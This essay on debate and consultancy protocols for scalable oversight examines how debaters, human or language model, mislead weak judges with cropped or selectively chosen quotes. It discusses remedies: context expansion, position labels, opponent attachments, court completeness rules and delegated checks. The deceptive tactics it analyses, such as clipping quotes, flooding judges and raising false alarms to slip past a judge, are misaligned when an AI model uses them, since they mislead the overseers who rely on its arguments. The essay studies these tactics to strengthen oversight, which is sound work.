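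Two protocols give the judge less opportunity to look anything up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares conditions in which the judge receives the problem alone, opening statements or a longer transcript, and does not list additional source text among the judge's inputs in any of them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which is about training models on feedback from other models, gives neither the judge nor the debaters a search tool. If a mathematical solution relies on an advanced outside result without proving it in full, the judge must mark the solution incorrect, partly because the model might have invented the result.

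A similar rule could support requests for expansion when no program can supply the text. The judge would give a quote no weight until the debater had provided the full window of surrounding text. This would have made the consultant's evasions about "Muck Man" pointless from the second speech onwards. A tight quote limit would then also harm honest debaters, so the requested text should not count towards the limit.

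### A dispute that one paragraph would settle

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate in which the judge needs to see more of the text around a quote but cannot ask for it. The researchers trained a small language model to win debates about QuALITY stories by having it argue against copies of itself. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on earlier judgments, read two speeches from each side and chose an answer.

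The question was why a family was travelling together. Debater A argued that they were missionaries who wanted to colonise new planets. It quoted a character named Reba, who looks forward to a "good-sized community" and says "we won't have to stop with one child". Debater B argued that the family hoped to make money. It quoted Grampa, who asks who made a hundred million dollars "out of it" and calls his relatives vultures waiting to inherit the money. In the second round, each debater accused the other of misinterpreting its quote. A called Grampa's words a personal grievance, and B said that Reba was talking only about having children. Both quotes were verified, but the judge had no way to tell which accusation was fair.

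The story is Gunn's *The Gravity Business* (1956), and its text shows that both accusations were largely fair. In the lines before Grampa's quote, the family is discussing his inventions, a gravity polarizer and a type of small spaceship. The money came from these, so the quote does not show that the family is travelling to get rich, as B claimed. B's answer was still the better one, and the next paragraph supports it. There, Grampa's daughter-in-law Joyce complains that he wasted the fortune and that the family must therefore "go searching for uranium and habitable worlds". Later she says that the trip "was going to make us all filthy rich".

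Reba's quote also becomes less convincing with a little more context. Shortly before it, she says "We're stuck", and the paragraph containing the quote begins with her urging the others to "make the best of what we've got". Their ship has broken down, so the large community is a response to being stranded, not the purpose of the trip.

Grampa's quote takes up its whole paragraph, so expanding it to the paragraph would add nothing. The next natural unit, the scene, is about 2,000 characters long. Doubling the 138-character quote twice gives a window of 552 characters. If the window grows equally in both directions, it includes both the mention of the inventions and Joyce's explanation of the journey. For Reba's quote, expanding to the paragraph works well because the paragraph starts nearly 280 characters before the quote.

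Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation influenced their judge. The judge was no more accurate after debates with two speeches per side than after debates with one, in which neither side could reply. The researchers suggest that either the debaters did not meaningfully refute each other or the judge gained nothing from reading the refutations. Another possible explanation, suggested by the debate about the family's journey, is that a judge who cannot look at the source may have to treat fair and unfair accusations alike. The experiment did not test this.

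### Quotes that nobody suspects

The obvious objection to expansion on request is that the judge has to suspect a quote before asking about it, and a well-chosen misleading quote doesn't look suspicious.

The study by Michael and colleagues contains such a case. In a consultancy about "The Cool War", the consultant defended the same wrong answer as the debater in the session described above. The wary judge asked for evidence for the other answer. The consultant quoted a report that the police had arrested two Cuban agents, but stopped mid-sentence, citing a lack of quote space. About 45 words and punctuation marks later, the Cubans say that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. Pashkov is a short, fat Russian, so this is strong evidence that he used them as scapegoats.

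The judge never asked for the rest of that passage. They asked for a summary, the first and last 500 characters of the story, and direct evidence of Pashkov's intentions. They then chose the wrong answer with 60% credence. They remarked that the consultant might be hiding something, but they did not know which quote to distrust.

A protocol can also expand every quote automatically, so that expansion does not depend on the judge's suspicion. A default of 300 characters on each side would have shown the Cubans' complaint, Joyce's explanation of the journey and the text that the consultant held back about "Muck Man". These cases favour automatic expansion because the decisive context happens to be close to the quote. Automatic expansion also makes the judge read the text around every harmless quote.

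Random requests involve less reading and can still discourage misleading quotes. Suppose that such a quote improves a debater's prospects by *g* if nobody expands it and worsens them by *c* if the judge does. If the judge expands each quote with probability *p*, the trick does not pay when:

> *pc* > (1 − *p*)*g*, that is, *p* > *g* / (*g* + *c*)

If the penalty for being caught is three times what the trick gains, the judge needs to expand slightly more than one quote in four. This calculation assumes that the window reaches the decisive context, that the judge recognises it, and that being caught brings a real penalty. The New York University judges usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, but the researchers did not tell them to impose the maximum penalty, because honest debaters make mistakes too. A judge may be unable to tell a careless quote from a deceptive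 one.

Varying the size of the window at random also makes it harder for debaters to choose quotes whose decisive context lies just outside it.

In a debate, the opponent can also tell the judge which quote to expand. An objection such as "expand Grampa's line" takes a few words, and the judge can check it at once, unlike the accusations in the family debate. A dishonest debater could exploit this by challenging sound quotes to use up the judge's reading budget. One remedy would be to count part of the added text against the challenger's quote allowance whenever the expansion doesn't change the judge's credence.

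## Locating a quote by its position in the document

An expansion usually gives the judge a few hundred more characters to read, while a location adds about ten. In the transcripts that Michael and colleagues published, the quote "We favor any disturbance close to the United States. May I sit down?" has the label "(2021-2038)", which adds 11 characters to the quote's 68. Participants called these labels line numbers, but the numbers are positions counted in words and punctuation marks from the start of the story.

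A protocol can express a location in several units:

- A character offset counts the characters before the quote. It puts any two quotes in order and gives the exact distance between them, but a judge who doesn't know the length of the document can't tell whether 14,000 is early or late.
- A line number works in the same way but changes with the width of the page.
- A paragraph number survives a change of layout but cannot order two quotes from the same paragraph.
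- A chapter number is easy for a person to interpret but very coarse. A chapter title may also supply some context of its own.

A label such as "chapter 3 of 12, 27% of the way through" combines two of these and is still very short.

### What the order of quotes can settle

Suppose the question is whether the captain was on board when somebody opened the airlock. A debater offers three verified quotes, and the table gives their character offsets in two possible versions of the story.

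| Quote | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The captain took the shuttle down to the colony" | 4,100 | 9,800 |
| "The airlock alarm began to ring" | 9,800 | 4,100 |
| "The captain's shuttle docked again" | 15,200 | 15,200 |

In version 1, the captain was away when the alarm rang. In version 2, the captain had not yet left, unless there was an earlier trip. Both versions contain the same quotes, and a debater can present them in any order, so the judge needs their offsets to tell the versions apart.

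Order mattered similarly in the debate about "The Cool War", a story in which Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. His remark about favouring disturbances near the United States is at position 2,021, he plants the Cubans' invoice at 3,711, and the report of their arrest is at 5,849. The judge correctly decided that Pashkov wanted scapegoats. One reason the judge gave was that all of that side's evidence came after the other side's, and that the other side had not contested it.

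In the consultancy on the same question, the judge also saw the remark and part of the arrest report, with their positions, and still chose the wrong answer. The consultant had not quoted the passage in which the invoice is planted. The order of the other two passages shows that the arrests followed the sale, but not that Pashkov caused them.

A quote's position reflects the order in which a story tells events, which may not be the order in which they happened. "The Avenger", another story from the study, opens with the narrator, Robert, describing how he killed a man named Peter. The words "Peter Karson was dead" are at position 78. The story then goes back in time, and Peter is alive and talking at position 5,579, which would confuse a judge who assumed that positions follow chronological order.

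The judge of the debate about this story made a different mistake with position. The question was what the reader can understand about the opening scene by the end of the story, and the debater on the correct side quoted a passage at position 440 about a tear running down the narrator's cheek. The judge objected that this side relied on early information and chose the other answer after a single round. But quotes from early in the story were appropriate because the question was about the opening scene.

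### Gaps and clusters

Positions also show when a debater has joined fragments from distant places. In a debate about "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the question was what gave a woman named Starre the right to claim an asteroid. One debater argued, wrongly, that her grandfather had bought it for her. In one sentence, this debater combined a company slogan from position 5, a remark about rich men's weddings from position 817 and half a sentence from position 4,019. The judge rejected the argument because none of the fragments mentions a purchase by the grandfather. The positions would have given a more cautious judge reason to doubt that the fragments belonged together.

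A judge can use position numbers to see how much text is missing between two quoted fragments, but not whether the missing text matters. In one of the debates between copies of GPT-4, a debater quoted "Imagine, they left a stolen car" and "an invoice for six cases of ammunition". The debater left out the seven words between them, "in the ambulance court and in it", which don't change the meaning. The consultant in the "Muck Man" session also left out seven words, but those showed that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling.

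When all the evidence for a claim comes from one small part of the document, the judge has a reason to ask about the rest. In the consultancy about "The Cool War", the judge repeatedly asked for evidence of Pashkov's motive, and the consultant kept returning to the scene where Pashkov meets the Cubans. That scene runs from about position 1,800 to 2,400 in a story that ends at almost 7,600, and the strongest evidence against the consultant's answer comes much later in the story.

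Clustered quotes are only a weak sign of a misleading case, however. In the "Cosmic Yo-Yo" debate, the side with the correct answer relied mainly on one passage, in which Starre explains that small asteroids belong by common law to whoever is on them. The other side's quotes came from all over the story. If judges rewarded widely spread quotes, debaters could easily add irrelevant ones from other parts of the document.

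An early quote also has more text after it in which things could change. If a debater quotes a character's plan from the first tenth of a story and nobody has quoted anything from the second half, the plan may have changed later in the story. The judge can't tell from the quote's location whether it did, but can use the location to decide where to look.

### What position leaves open

Position does not reveal irony, and it does not identify the speaker. Mara's confession is a lie wherever it occurs in the story.

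A judge can sometimes make a reasonable guess about a quote's context from its position. In a debate about "Jupiter's Joke", one side quoted a passage to show that the scorpion-like creatures on Jupiter were not ferocious. The judge noticed that the passage came thousands of characters before the protagonist met any of them, and guessed that someone else was describing them from hearsay. To know who was speaking, the judge would have needed the text around the quote.

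Debaters can also give distance too much weight. In the debate about "Stalemate in Space," the debaters disagreed about who shot a character named Lord Kane. One said it was Evelyn and quoted a passage that placed her on a balcony shortly before the shooting. The other blamed a different woman and objected that the passage came 1,000 words before the killing. The actual gap was about 860 words and punctuation marks, but its size matters little if the same scene continues across the gap, and position alone cannot show whether it does.

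The judge then faulted the opponent for quoting a passage from after the killing. The criticism was fair, but it led to the wrong verdict. The question was whether Perat, a high official, trusted Evelyn or manipulated her, and the opponent argued for the correct answer. Michael and colleagues explain that the opponent had chosen to lie about the story and lost because the other side exposed the lie. The quote's position helped the judge with the dispute over the shooting, but that dispute did not determine whether Perat trusted Evelyn.

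### Quotes in story order on the judge's screen

In the New York University debates, the right panel of the judge's screen showed the transcript, with the quotes where the debaters had used them. The left panel listed the same quotes in the order they appear in the story. Michael and colleagues included this list so that judges of long debates could follow the sequence of the passages and see how they relate.

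The second panel sorts quotes by position so the judge doesn't have to do it by hand. It also places opposing sides' quotes from the same scene next to each other, even if several speeches separate them in the transcript. The panel only rearranges text the judge has already seen, so it uses none of the debaters' quote allowance.

Position numbers also save space in arguments, because a debater can use them to build on earlier evidence without quoting it again. In the last speech of the consultancy about "The Cool War", for example, the consultant referred the judge back to several earlier quotes by their numbers alone.

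### Asking for text by number

Besides naming quotes by line number, the judge of a consultancy can use positions to explore unquoted parts of the story. The advice from the study's feedback sessions is to choose places that seem likely to be interesting or to choose at random, and also to ask for blocks of text from the beginning and the end, using the consultant's full quote allowance.

A judge who cites position numbers can request text precisely enough to tell whether the other side has provided it. In the "Muck Man" consultancy, the judge asked for the text between positions 844 and 866, then 1,172 to 1,186, then 786 to 828, in decreasing order of priority. These three gaps total 78 words and punctuation marks. A request for "more context" would have let the consultant choose the text.

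Random sampling is much less likely to find a particular passage. In a 27,700-character story, a random 500-character block has less than a 2% chance of containing a given short sentence. A judge would have to read about half the story for an even chance of finding it. Skipping the parts already quoted hardly improves the odds, because about 94% of the story is unquoted in the average consultancy.

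Sampling works better when the decisive context consists of many small clues. If 20 short clues are evenly spaced through the story, a random block has about a one-in-three chance of containing one. The judge still has to recognise the clue, which may look unremarkable on its own.

In the consultancy about "The Cool War", the judge requested one block from the beginning of the story and one from the end, and neither mentioned the Cubans, whose part of the plot lies in between. Both were reasonable places to look, because the beginning of a story often introduces the setting and the end may reverse what came before.

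### Tying a quote to one place in the text

A program can report a quote's location only if it knows which occurrence of the words the debater means. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, which uses language models to extract facts from Slovak judgments. In their example, about a drunk driver, the date 24 October 2021 appears three times, once for the drive and once for each of two breath tests, so a copied date could refer to any of them. Asking the model for character offsets is also unreliable, because small differences in spacing, punctuation or counting make them wrong. The researchers therefore have the model copy the text, align the copy with the original and put numbered tags around the matching passage. Later steps refer to the tag. The alignment still needs a way to choose between identical phrases.

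The World Wide Web Consortium, or W3C, which sets standards for the web, offers one in its model for annotating web pages. It allows a program to identify a passage by its words together with a snippet of the text before and after them, and to store its start and end positions as well. Suppose that Mara's brother later uses the same words, "I opened the airlock". The record for Mara's confession could then look like this:

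| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Exact text | I opened the airlock |
| Prefix | The inspector waited. " |
| Suffix | ," Mara told the |
| Start | 14,210 |
| End | 14,230 |

The suffix distinguishes her words from her brother's. If the prefix and suffix still fit several places, programs that follow the standard treat all of them as matches. A debate protocol would work better if it rejected the quote until the debater identified one place, since otherwise a debater could attribute the brother's words to Mara. The program could also show the judge the prefix and suffix as a very small amount of context, and should then set their length itself so that the debater cannot trim them.

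Removing punctuation before matching, as Khan and colleagues' verification program does, means that the match gives a position in the stripped text rather than the original. If punctuation makes up 3% of a 27,700-character story, a position near the end will be off by about 800 characters. Recording the original position of each remaining character solves this.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFs*. They tested it on 18,580 quotes from chemistry papers, where line breaks, special symbols and citation markers often prevent an exact match. Ordinary text search found 43.6% of the quotes, and their system found about 92%. Members of their own laboratory checked the passages the system highlighted and judged nearly all of them exactly right.

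Part of this improvement comes from accepting approximate matches, which would be dangerous in a debate. When an exact search fails, the system looks for a passage that shares words with the quote in the same order. It divides the number of shared words by the word count of the longer of the two and accepts a score of 0.8 or more. By this rule, "Mara did open the airlock" matches "Mara did not open the airlock" with a score of 5/6, or 0.83. Approximate matching can help find the source of a quote that was altered by accident, but a protocol should not use it to verify quotes.

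Positions also change between editions. The W3C standard describes stored positions as "very brittle" when the source changes and recommends recording which version they refer to, for instance by linking to a saved copy. In a debate, the simplest solution is for everyone to use one fixed copy. Lawyers often cannot do this, so digital copies of court opinions may mark where each printed page begins. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false legal citations, uses these markers. Under its instructions, a citation is false if the quoted words are real but appear on a different page from the one cited. If a copy has no page markers, the checker can assess only the words.

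### Model citations that include positions

Commercial systems already attach locations to quotes. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes three kinds of location: character ranges for plain text, page numbers for PDFs, and block numbers for documents that the user has divided into blocks. The model marks its citations in a standard format, and software converts these marks into the quoted text and its location. The feature cannot cite scanned PDFs without readable text.

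A page number is enough to find a passage, but it doesn't show which of two quotes on the same page comes first, so a debate about a PDF would need a more precise position for each quote.

The feature also divides plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the smallest passage it can cite is one sentence. In a debate, this would prevent some tricks that word-for-word matching allows. A debater could no longer quote "Mara opened the airlock" from "Nobody believed that Mara opened the airlock", but could still quote her confession and leave out the next sentence.

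## Letting the opposing side attach adjacent text

An opponent who has read the story can supply the sentence after Mara's confession without waiting for a request. The judge doesn't have to suspect the quote or guess how much more to read, because the opponent knows where the decisive context is and stands to lose if the judge never sees it. Attachment therefore helps where expansion on request fails, when a misleading quote looks innocent and the judge wouldn't think to ask for more.

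A protocol could run it like this:

1. Both debaters submit their speeches, which the judge doesn't see yet.
2. Each debater reads the other's quotes and may select source text that directly precedes or follows one of them.
3. A program checks that the selected text matches the source and borders the quote.
4. The judge receives the speeches, with each attachment beside its quote.

The New York University debates already released both speeches in each round together, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. But the debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, so the judge couldn't see a correction before the second round. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round. The second step above would have given the opponent a chance to correct a quote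 even in those debates.

An ordinary rebuttal quote, like those in Ought's experiment, can come from anywhere in the source and counts against the rebutter's own allowance. An attachment has to border the quote and stays with it, so a judge who goes back to the quote also sees the correction. A protocol needs both, because a short attachment to Mara's confession can't include her brother's confession thirty pages later.

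The opponent also chooses what to leave out. In the debate about *The Gravity Business*, debater A, defending the wrong answer, could fairly have attached the lines before Grampa's quote, which show that his fortune came from his inventions. But A had no reason to attach the next paragraph, in which Joyce says the family is travelling because he wasted the money. So the quoting side needs the right to extend its own quote in reply.

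If attaching text is easy, the lack of an attachment is also evidence that a quote is fair. Suppose that 30% of quotes are misleading, and that opponents attach a correction to 90% of these and leave fair quotes alone. A quote without an attachment then has only a 4% chance of being misleading (0.03 / 0.73). If opponents catch just half of the misleading quotes, the chance is 18% (0.15 / 0.85), and the judge can't safely assume that a quote without an attachment is fair.

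### Who pays for the extra text

Correcting a misleading quote often takes more text than making one. If each side may quote 250 characters per turn, as in the New York University debates, an opponent who needs to quote 400 characters to correct a misleading 80-character quote can't do so in one turn.

If the attachment counts against the opponent's allowance, it takes up one whole turn and 150 characters of the next. That leaves the opponent 100 characters for its own evidence over the two turns, while the side that misled the judge has 420. Three such misleading quotes fit into a single turn, and correcting them all would take 1,200 characters, or almost five turns. The debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so the judge would probably decide before the opponent had finished.

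If the attached text counts toward the quoting side's limit, that side has used 480 of its 500 characters, which reverses the incentive. A debater who expects this does better to include the awkward sentence from the start, since doing so uses no more characters and looks more honest. However, the opponent can also attach 400 harmless characters to a fair quote and use up most of the other side's limit.

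A separate allowance protects both sides' evidence at the judge's expense. The table shows the position after two turns each, in characters.

| Who pays | Left for the quoting side | Left for the attaching side | Most source text the judge may have to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attaching side | 420 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The quoting side | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Neither, with a separate allowance of 400 per side | 420 | 500 | 1,800 |

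The separate allowance should cover the whole debate. If it renewed every round, attachments could add about 2,160 characters to an average debate. That is nearly 8% of an average story, while judges in the human debates saw only 3.5% in total. A fixed allowance also makes the opponent save it for the most misleading quotes.

A single long correction would use up a 400-character allowance, so a second misleading quote could still go uncorrected. If the attachment lowers the judge's credence in the quoting side's answer, it would help to refund the attaching side's allowance for the next round and count the attachment's length against the quoting side instead. This combination looks better than any of the three rules alone, though the New York University study didn't test it.

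### Flooding, distraction and false alarms

A debater can attach text to every opposing quote just to use up the judge's reading budget. This could work especially well on model judges, which tend to rate longer arguments higher. A cap on the total length of attachments limits this tactic.

A cap doesn't prevent a debater from attaching something short and distracting. Suppose one side quotes "The captain took the shuttle down to the colony" to show that he was away when the alarm rang. The opponent attaches the next sentence, in which he meets a smuggler there. That sentence is irrelevant to where the captain was, but it may turn the judge against him. If attachments must border the quote, the opponent can't search the whole story for the most damaging irrelevant passage.

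The adjacency rule also excludes useful context a page away, and a dishonest debater can choose quotes to exploit this. One compromise is to let an attachment skip some text within the same scene if the program shows how much text was skipped. Anything further away would have to be an ordinary rebuttal quote.

The third abuse is to attach text to a fair quote to make the quote look suspicious. Even if the added text is harmless, the judge may assume the opponent had a reason for adding it. Michael and colleagues report that judges sometimes chose the wrong answer because the dishonest debater had convinced them the honest one was lying.

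A protocol can discourage false alarms by penalising attachments that don't change the judge's credence. For each one, the program could deduct twice the attachment's length from the attaching side's allowance. The judge would have to record a credence before and after reading each attachment. In the New York University debates, judges gave one credence per turn, after reading both speeches, which would not isolate the effect of a single passage.

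This penalty has two weaknesses. It punishes an honest debater when the judge fails to understand their correction, and judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates with wrong verdicts. It also doesn't apply when a distracting attachment changes the judge's mind. The quoting side's right to reply is the main protection against such attachments.

### How often opponents miss the chance

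Attachment depends on the opponent noticing the problem and acting on it. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates with wrong verdicts (11 of 24), the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. In 21% of them, the honest debater had failed to respond to the other side. Fifteen of the 19 participants had at least a year of experience in competitive debate, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation.

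The 46% is a share of the judges' errors, not the rate at which opponents miss misleading quotes. The 11 debates are about 7% of the 154 in the study. The researchers tagged only the debates that judges got wrong, so the count leaves out any chances that honest debaters missed in debates they won. The category includes evidence from anywhere in the story, so a right to attach neighbouring text would have addressed only some of these failures.

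The researchers see the finding as partly encouraging because they expect stronger debaters to use the evidence better. Judges were right after 84% of debates between people and 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4, which fits that expectation. But the difference was not statistically significant, and people and GPT-4 differ in more than debating skill.

The researchers also expect dishonest debaters to improve, which could matter a lot. In their consultancies, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, but only 60% of the time when a person did. A more skilled opponent will more easily spot a quote that ends one sentence too early. But a more skilled deceiver can avoid such quotes and rely on passages whose decisive context is spread over the whole document, where attaching adjacent text does little to help.

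Using the same model on both sides would prevent a mismatch in skill. Michael and colleagues make this point in a comparison with lawsuits, where the outcome can depend on which side has the better lawyer. But copies of one model may share blind spots, so both could miss a quote that misleads by accident.

### The rule of completeness in American courts

Trial lawyers have long had a right similar to attachment. When one party introduces all or part of a statement, Rule 106 of the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence* lets the other side insist that the court also hear any other part, or any separate statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

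The rule also lets the other side demand the missing part "at that time", so it doesn't have to wait until it presents its own case. A debate protocol can do the same by collecting attachments before the judge reads the speeches.

The current wording dates from 2023. Until then, the rule covered only written and recorded statements, and courts disagreed about whether the missing part could be admitted if it was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Some courts let a party introduce a misleading portion and then exclude the rest as hearsay. The committee report accompanying the amendments that the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) sent to Congress rejects this, on the grounds that a party that presents part of a statement misleadingly forfeits the right to exclude whatever is necessary to correct the impression. The amended rule covers all statements, including unrecorded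 spoken ones. The committee's note, reprinted in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), refers to the "existing fairness standard", so the test itself stayed the same.

Fairness is a more flexible test than adjacency. Since the federal rule extends to "any other statement", the correction may come from a different document. Courts in North Carolina are stricter about confessions. According to the UNC School of Government's *Rule of Completeness*, if the prosecution introduces only part of a confession, the defence may present related parts, even self-serving ones, but only from the same verbal transaction. Self-serving attachments should be allowed too, because a debater will hardly ever attach text that doesn't help its own side.

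North Carolina's rule also requires the side that introduced the part to introduce the remainder, which resembles counting an attachment against the side that quoted. The federal rule doesn't specify who introduces the remainder.

Courts can also limit flooding under Rule 403, which lets them exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by dangers such as misleading the jury, wasting time or needless repetition. Someone has to read the material to rule on it. In a jury trial, the court can do this without the jury, and Rule 103 requires it to keep inadmissible evidence from the jury as far as practicable. A debate judge who had to rule on each attachment would have to spend time reading it first, and could not easily forget a distracting one. Limits on length and distance are less precise, but a program can enforce them before the judge sees anything.

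### Evidence rules in competitive debate

In competitive debate, the opponent may never have seen the source of a quote, so the rules have to provide access to it. The *High School Unified Manual* (2025) of the National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA), an American league for school debaters, lets debaters read only part of a passage aloud, but the words they skip must remain in the written text. They must mark the parts they read and may not shorten a passage with an ellipsis unless the original contains one. The NSDA's *LD, PF, and Policy Debate Evidence Rules*, a guide for judges, explains that the text must be complete so that debaters and judges can examine a quote in full context.

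An opponent may also ask for the source during the round, and the judge may ask for it at the end. A debater can comply by providing a copy of the page that contains the quote and the pages before and after it. This is far more text than the attachments above, but most of it goes unread unless somebody disputes the quote. Any correction takes up the opponent's speaking time, which is five minutes per rebuttal in policy debate, one of the league's formats.

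A debater who has the source but declines to provide it promptly commits the same violation as one who cites evidence that doesn't exist. The penalty is loss of the round and, in most cases, disqualification from the tournament.

The NSDA manual defines several other violations:

- Distortion means adding or deleting words in a way that significantly alters the author's conclusion.
- Clipping means claiming to have read all of the marked text while skipping some of it.
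- A straw argument is a position that an author describes in order to refute or characterise it. A debater breaks the rules by presenting it as the author's own view.

The last of these rules covers a quote from a passage that the source later rejects. But Mara's confession would break none of them, since the words are complete and she really says them. An opponent would have to explain in a speech why the quote misleads.

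For distortion, clipping and non-existent evidence, a debater can instead make a formal allegation. The judge stops the round and examines the evidence. If the allegation is correct, the accused side loses, and otherwise the accuser does. This deters frivolous accusations, but it does so unevenly. Let *w* be the accuser's chance of winning without the allegation and *q* the chance that the judge upholds it. Ignoring penalties beyond the round, making the allegation pays only if:

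> *q* > *w*

When an allegation decides the round, a debater with a 70% chance of winning should stay silent even when 60% sure of a violation, while one with a 20% chance should make an allegation even if it has only a 25% chance of success. A debate protocol that ended the session over a disputed attachment would create the same bad incentives. A deduction proportional to the attachment's length puts less at stake and better fits disputes about context, since quotes can be misleading to different degrees. The league also allows informal challenges to evidence, which judges treat like any other argument, with no automatic penalty.

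### An excerpt that both sides accept

Debaters could also agree on the context of a disputed quote before the judge reads anything. Each side would propose a stretch of surrounding text, and the judge would receive one excerpt that both accept. This would spare the judge a series of attachments and counter-attachments, but opponents may have little reason to agree on an informative excerpt.

The scoring rule in the New York University debates shows why. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. Suppose that the judge is at 50% and that an ambiguous passage would move the credence to either 90% or 10%. The debaters can't predict which, and consider both equally likely. Each debater's expected score is then:

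> Without the passage: log₂ 0.5 = −1
>
> With the passage: ½(log₂ 0.9 + log₂ 0.1) ≈ −1.74

Both debaters do better by leaving the passage out, even though the judge would learn from it. If their score were simply the judge's credence, they would be indifferent to including it, which is hardly better for the judge. When they can predict the passage's effect, one of them will object to it. It would be safer for a program to supply a standard window of surrounding text, which the debaters could agree to expand but never to shorten.

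The closest experiment is about agreement on answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models difficult multiple-choice questions from three sets of expert-level problems. They kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each model defended its first answer throughout. In disagreement resolution, both models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then chose the final answer. The experiment had no hidden document, and the models were not asked to agree on excerpts.

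On average, the judge was right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after reading arguments the two models had written independently, and 49.2% after debate. But the better model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who knew which model to trust could have done slightly better by always accepting its first answer.

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. These figures come from only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict in a debate, while weaker ones find it easier to check a consensus.

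The judges checked very little, though. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judges accepted the agreed answer in all but two of those cases. Given the overall accuracy, more than a third of the agreed answers must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call such cases "agreement traps". A judge who treats an agreed excerpt as complete could fall into a similar trap if both sides omit the decisive context.

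The study also assumes that the models are broadly honest and share the aim of finding the right answer. Debaters with fixed, opposing answers do not share that aim, and the researchers leave a version with assigned positions to future work.

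## Having the context checked by someone other than the judge

A judge can learn about the text around a quote without reading it. The judge writes a narrow question, and another person or model reads the passage and answers it. For Mara's confession, the judge might ask whether the surrounding text gives any reason to think she was lying. A checker who reads the next sentence will answer yes.

The judge has barely any more to read, even if the checker reads a whole chapter. A checker can therefore cover far more text than an expansion could show, including the page much later in the story where her brother confesses. But the judge has to ask the right question and rely on someone else's reading.

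### A context check as a step in an argument

In factored evaluation, a context check can be one more step, which goes to a fresh judge. Here is a small argument with two such checks:

```
Claim: Mara opened the airlock
├── A. Mara admitted opening it
│   └── Quote: "I opened the airlock"
│       └── Does the paragraph around this quote
│           change what it shows?
└── B. Mara was on duty at the time
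    └── Quote: "Mara had the night watch"
        └── Does the paragraph around this quote
            change what it shows?
```

Suppose that each paragraph is 600 characters long. The five participants then read the following amounts of source text.

| Participant | Task | Characters of source text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of the main claim | Decide whether A and B, if true, establish the claim | 0 |
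| Judge of A | Decide whether the first quote supports A | 20 |
| Judge of B | Decide whether the second quote supports B | 24 |
| Checker of the first quote | Read the paragraph around it | 600 |
| Checker of the second quote | Read the paragraph around it | 600 |

Delegation limits how much any one participant reads but doesn't reduce the total, since a single judge who expanded both quotes would also read 1,200 characters. In an argument with 50 quotes, a single judge would have to read 30,000 characters, more than an average QuALITY story, while each checker would still read 600. Using several readers per step, as Ought did, multiplies the total.

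In the tree above, a checker who sees only the quote and subclaim A can correctly reply that the paragraph changes nothing, because Mara did admit opening the airlock. Her lie matters for the main claim, which this checker has not seen. The judge of the main claim then receives two well-supported subclaims and may accept a false conclusion.

The question therefore has to include what the argument uses the quote for, as in "Does this paragraph give a reason to doubt that Mara opened the airlock?" Models do not always do this. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had a language model split questions into subquestions and answer each one separately, and the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context.

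### Wording the question

Models are bad at noticing what is missing, so asking one whether the quote leaves out anything important may not work well. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied models that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

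The researchers measured how often a model scored the flawed copy below the correct one; guessing would score 50%. Across eight designs, the models did this 79–94% of the time when the researchers had added or altered something, but only 50–63% of the time when they had removed a fact. Rewording the prompt or taking votes did not make the models usable for finding omissions.

The models did better when they first listed the facts established in the transcript and then looked for each fact in the note, but they still missed most omissions. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes. A more cautious version flagged 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms.

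A context check could use the same method. The checker would list what the surrounding paragraph establishes, then state whether each item casts doubt on the debater's claim. For Mara's confession, the list would include that she was lying. The second step needs different wording from the clinical version. A clinical note should be reasonably complete, but a quote always leaves out nearly everything, so a checker who simply reported omissions would object to every quote.

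People may need less help noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians noticed them about as often as other errors.

### What a yes or no leaves out

If the checker tells the judge, "Yes, the paragraph changes what the quote shows," the paragraph could reveal that the speaker is lying or that the speaker sounds slightly unsure. The judge can't tell which, and can't notice if the checker has misunderstood the passage.

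Small clues don't reach the judge. The earlier calculation with ten weak quotes showed that independent clues can add up to a strong case. But if ten checkers each read one passage with such a clue, each could reasonably answer that the passage changes little, and the judge would receive ten noes without learning that the clues together make a strong case.

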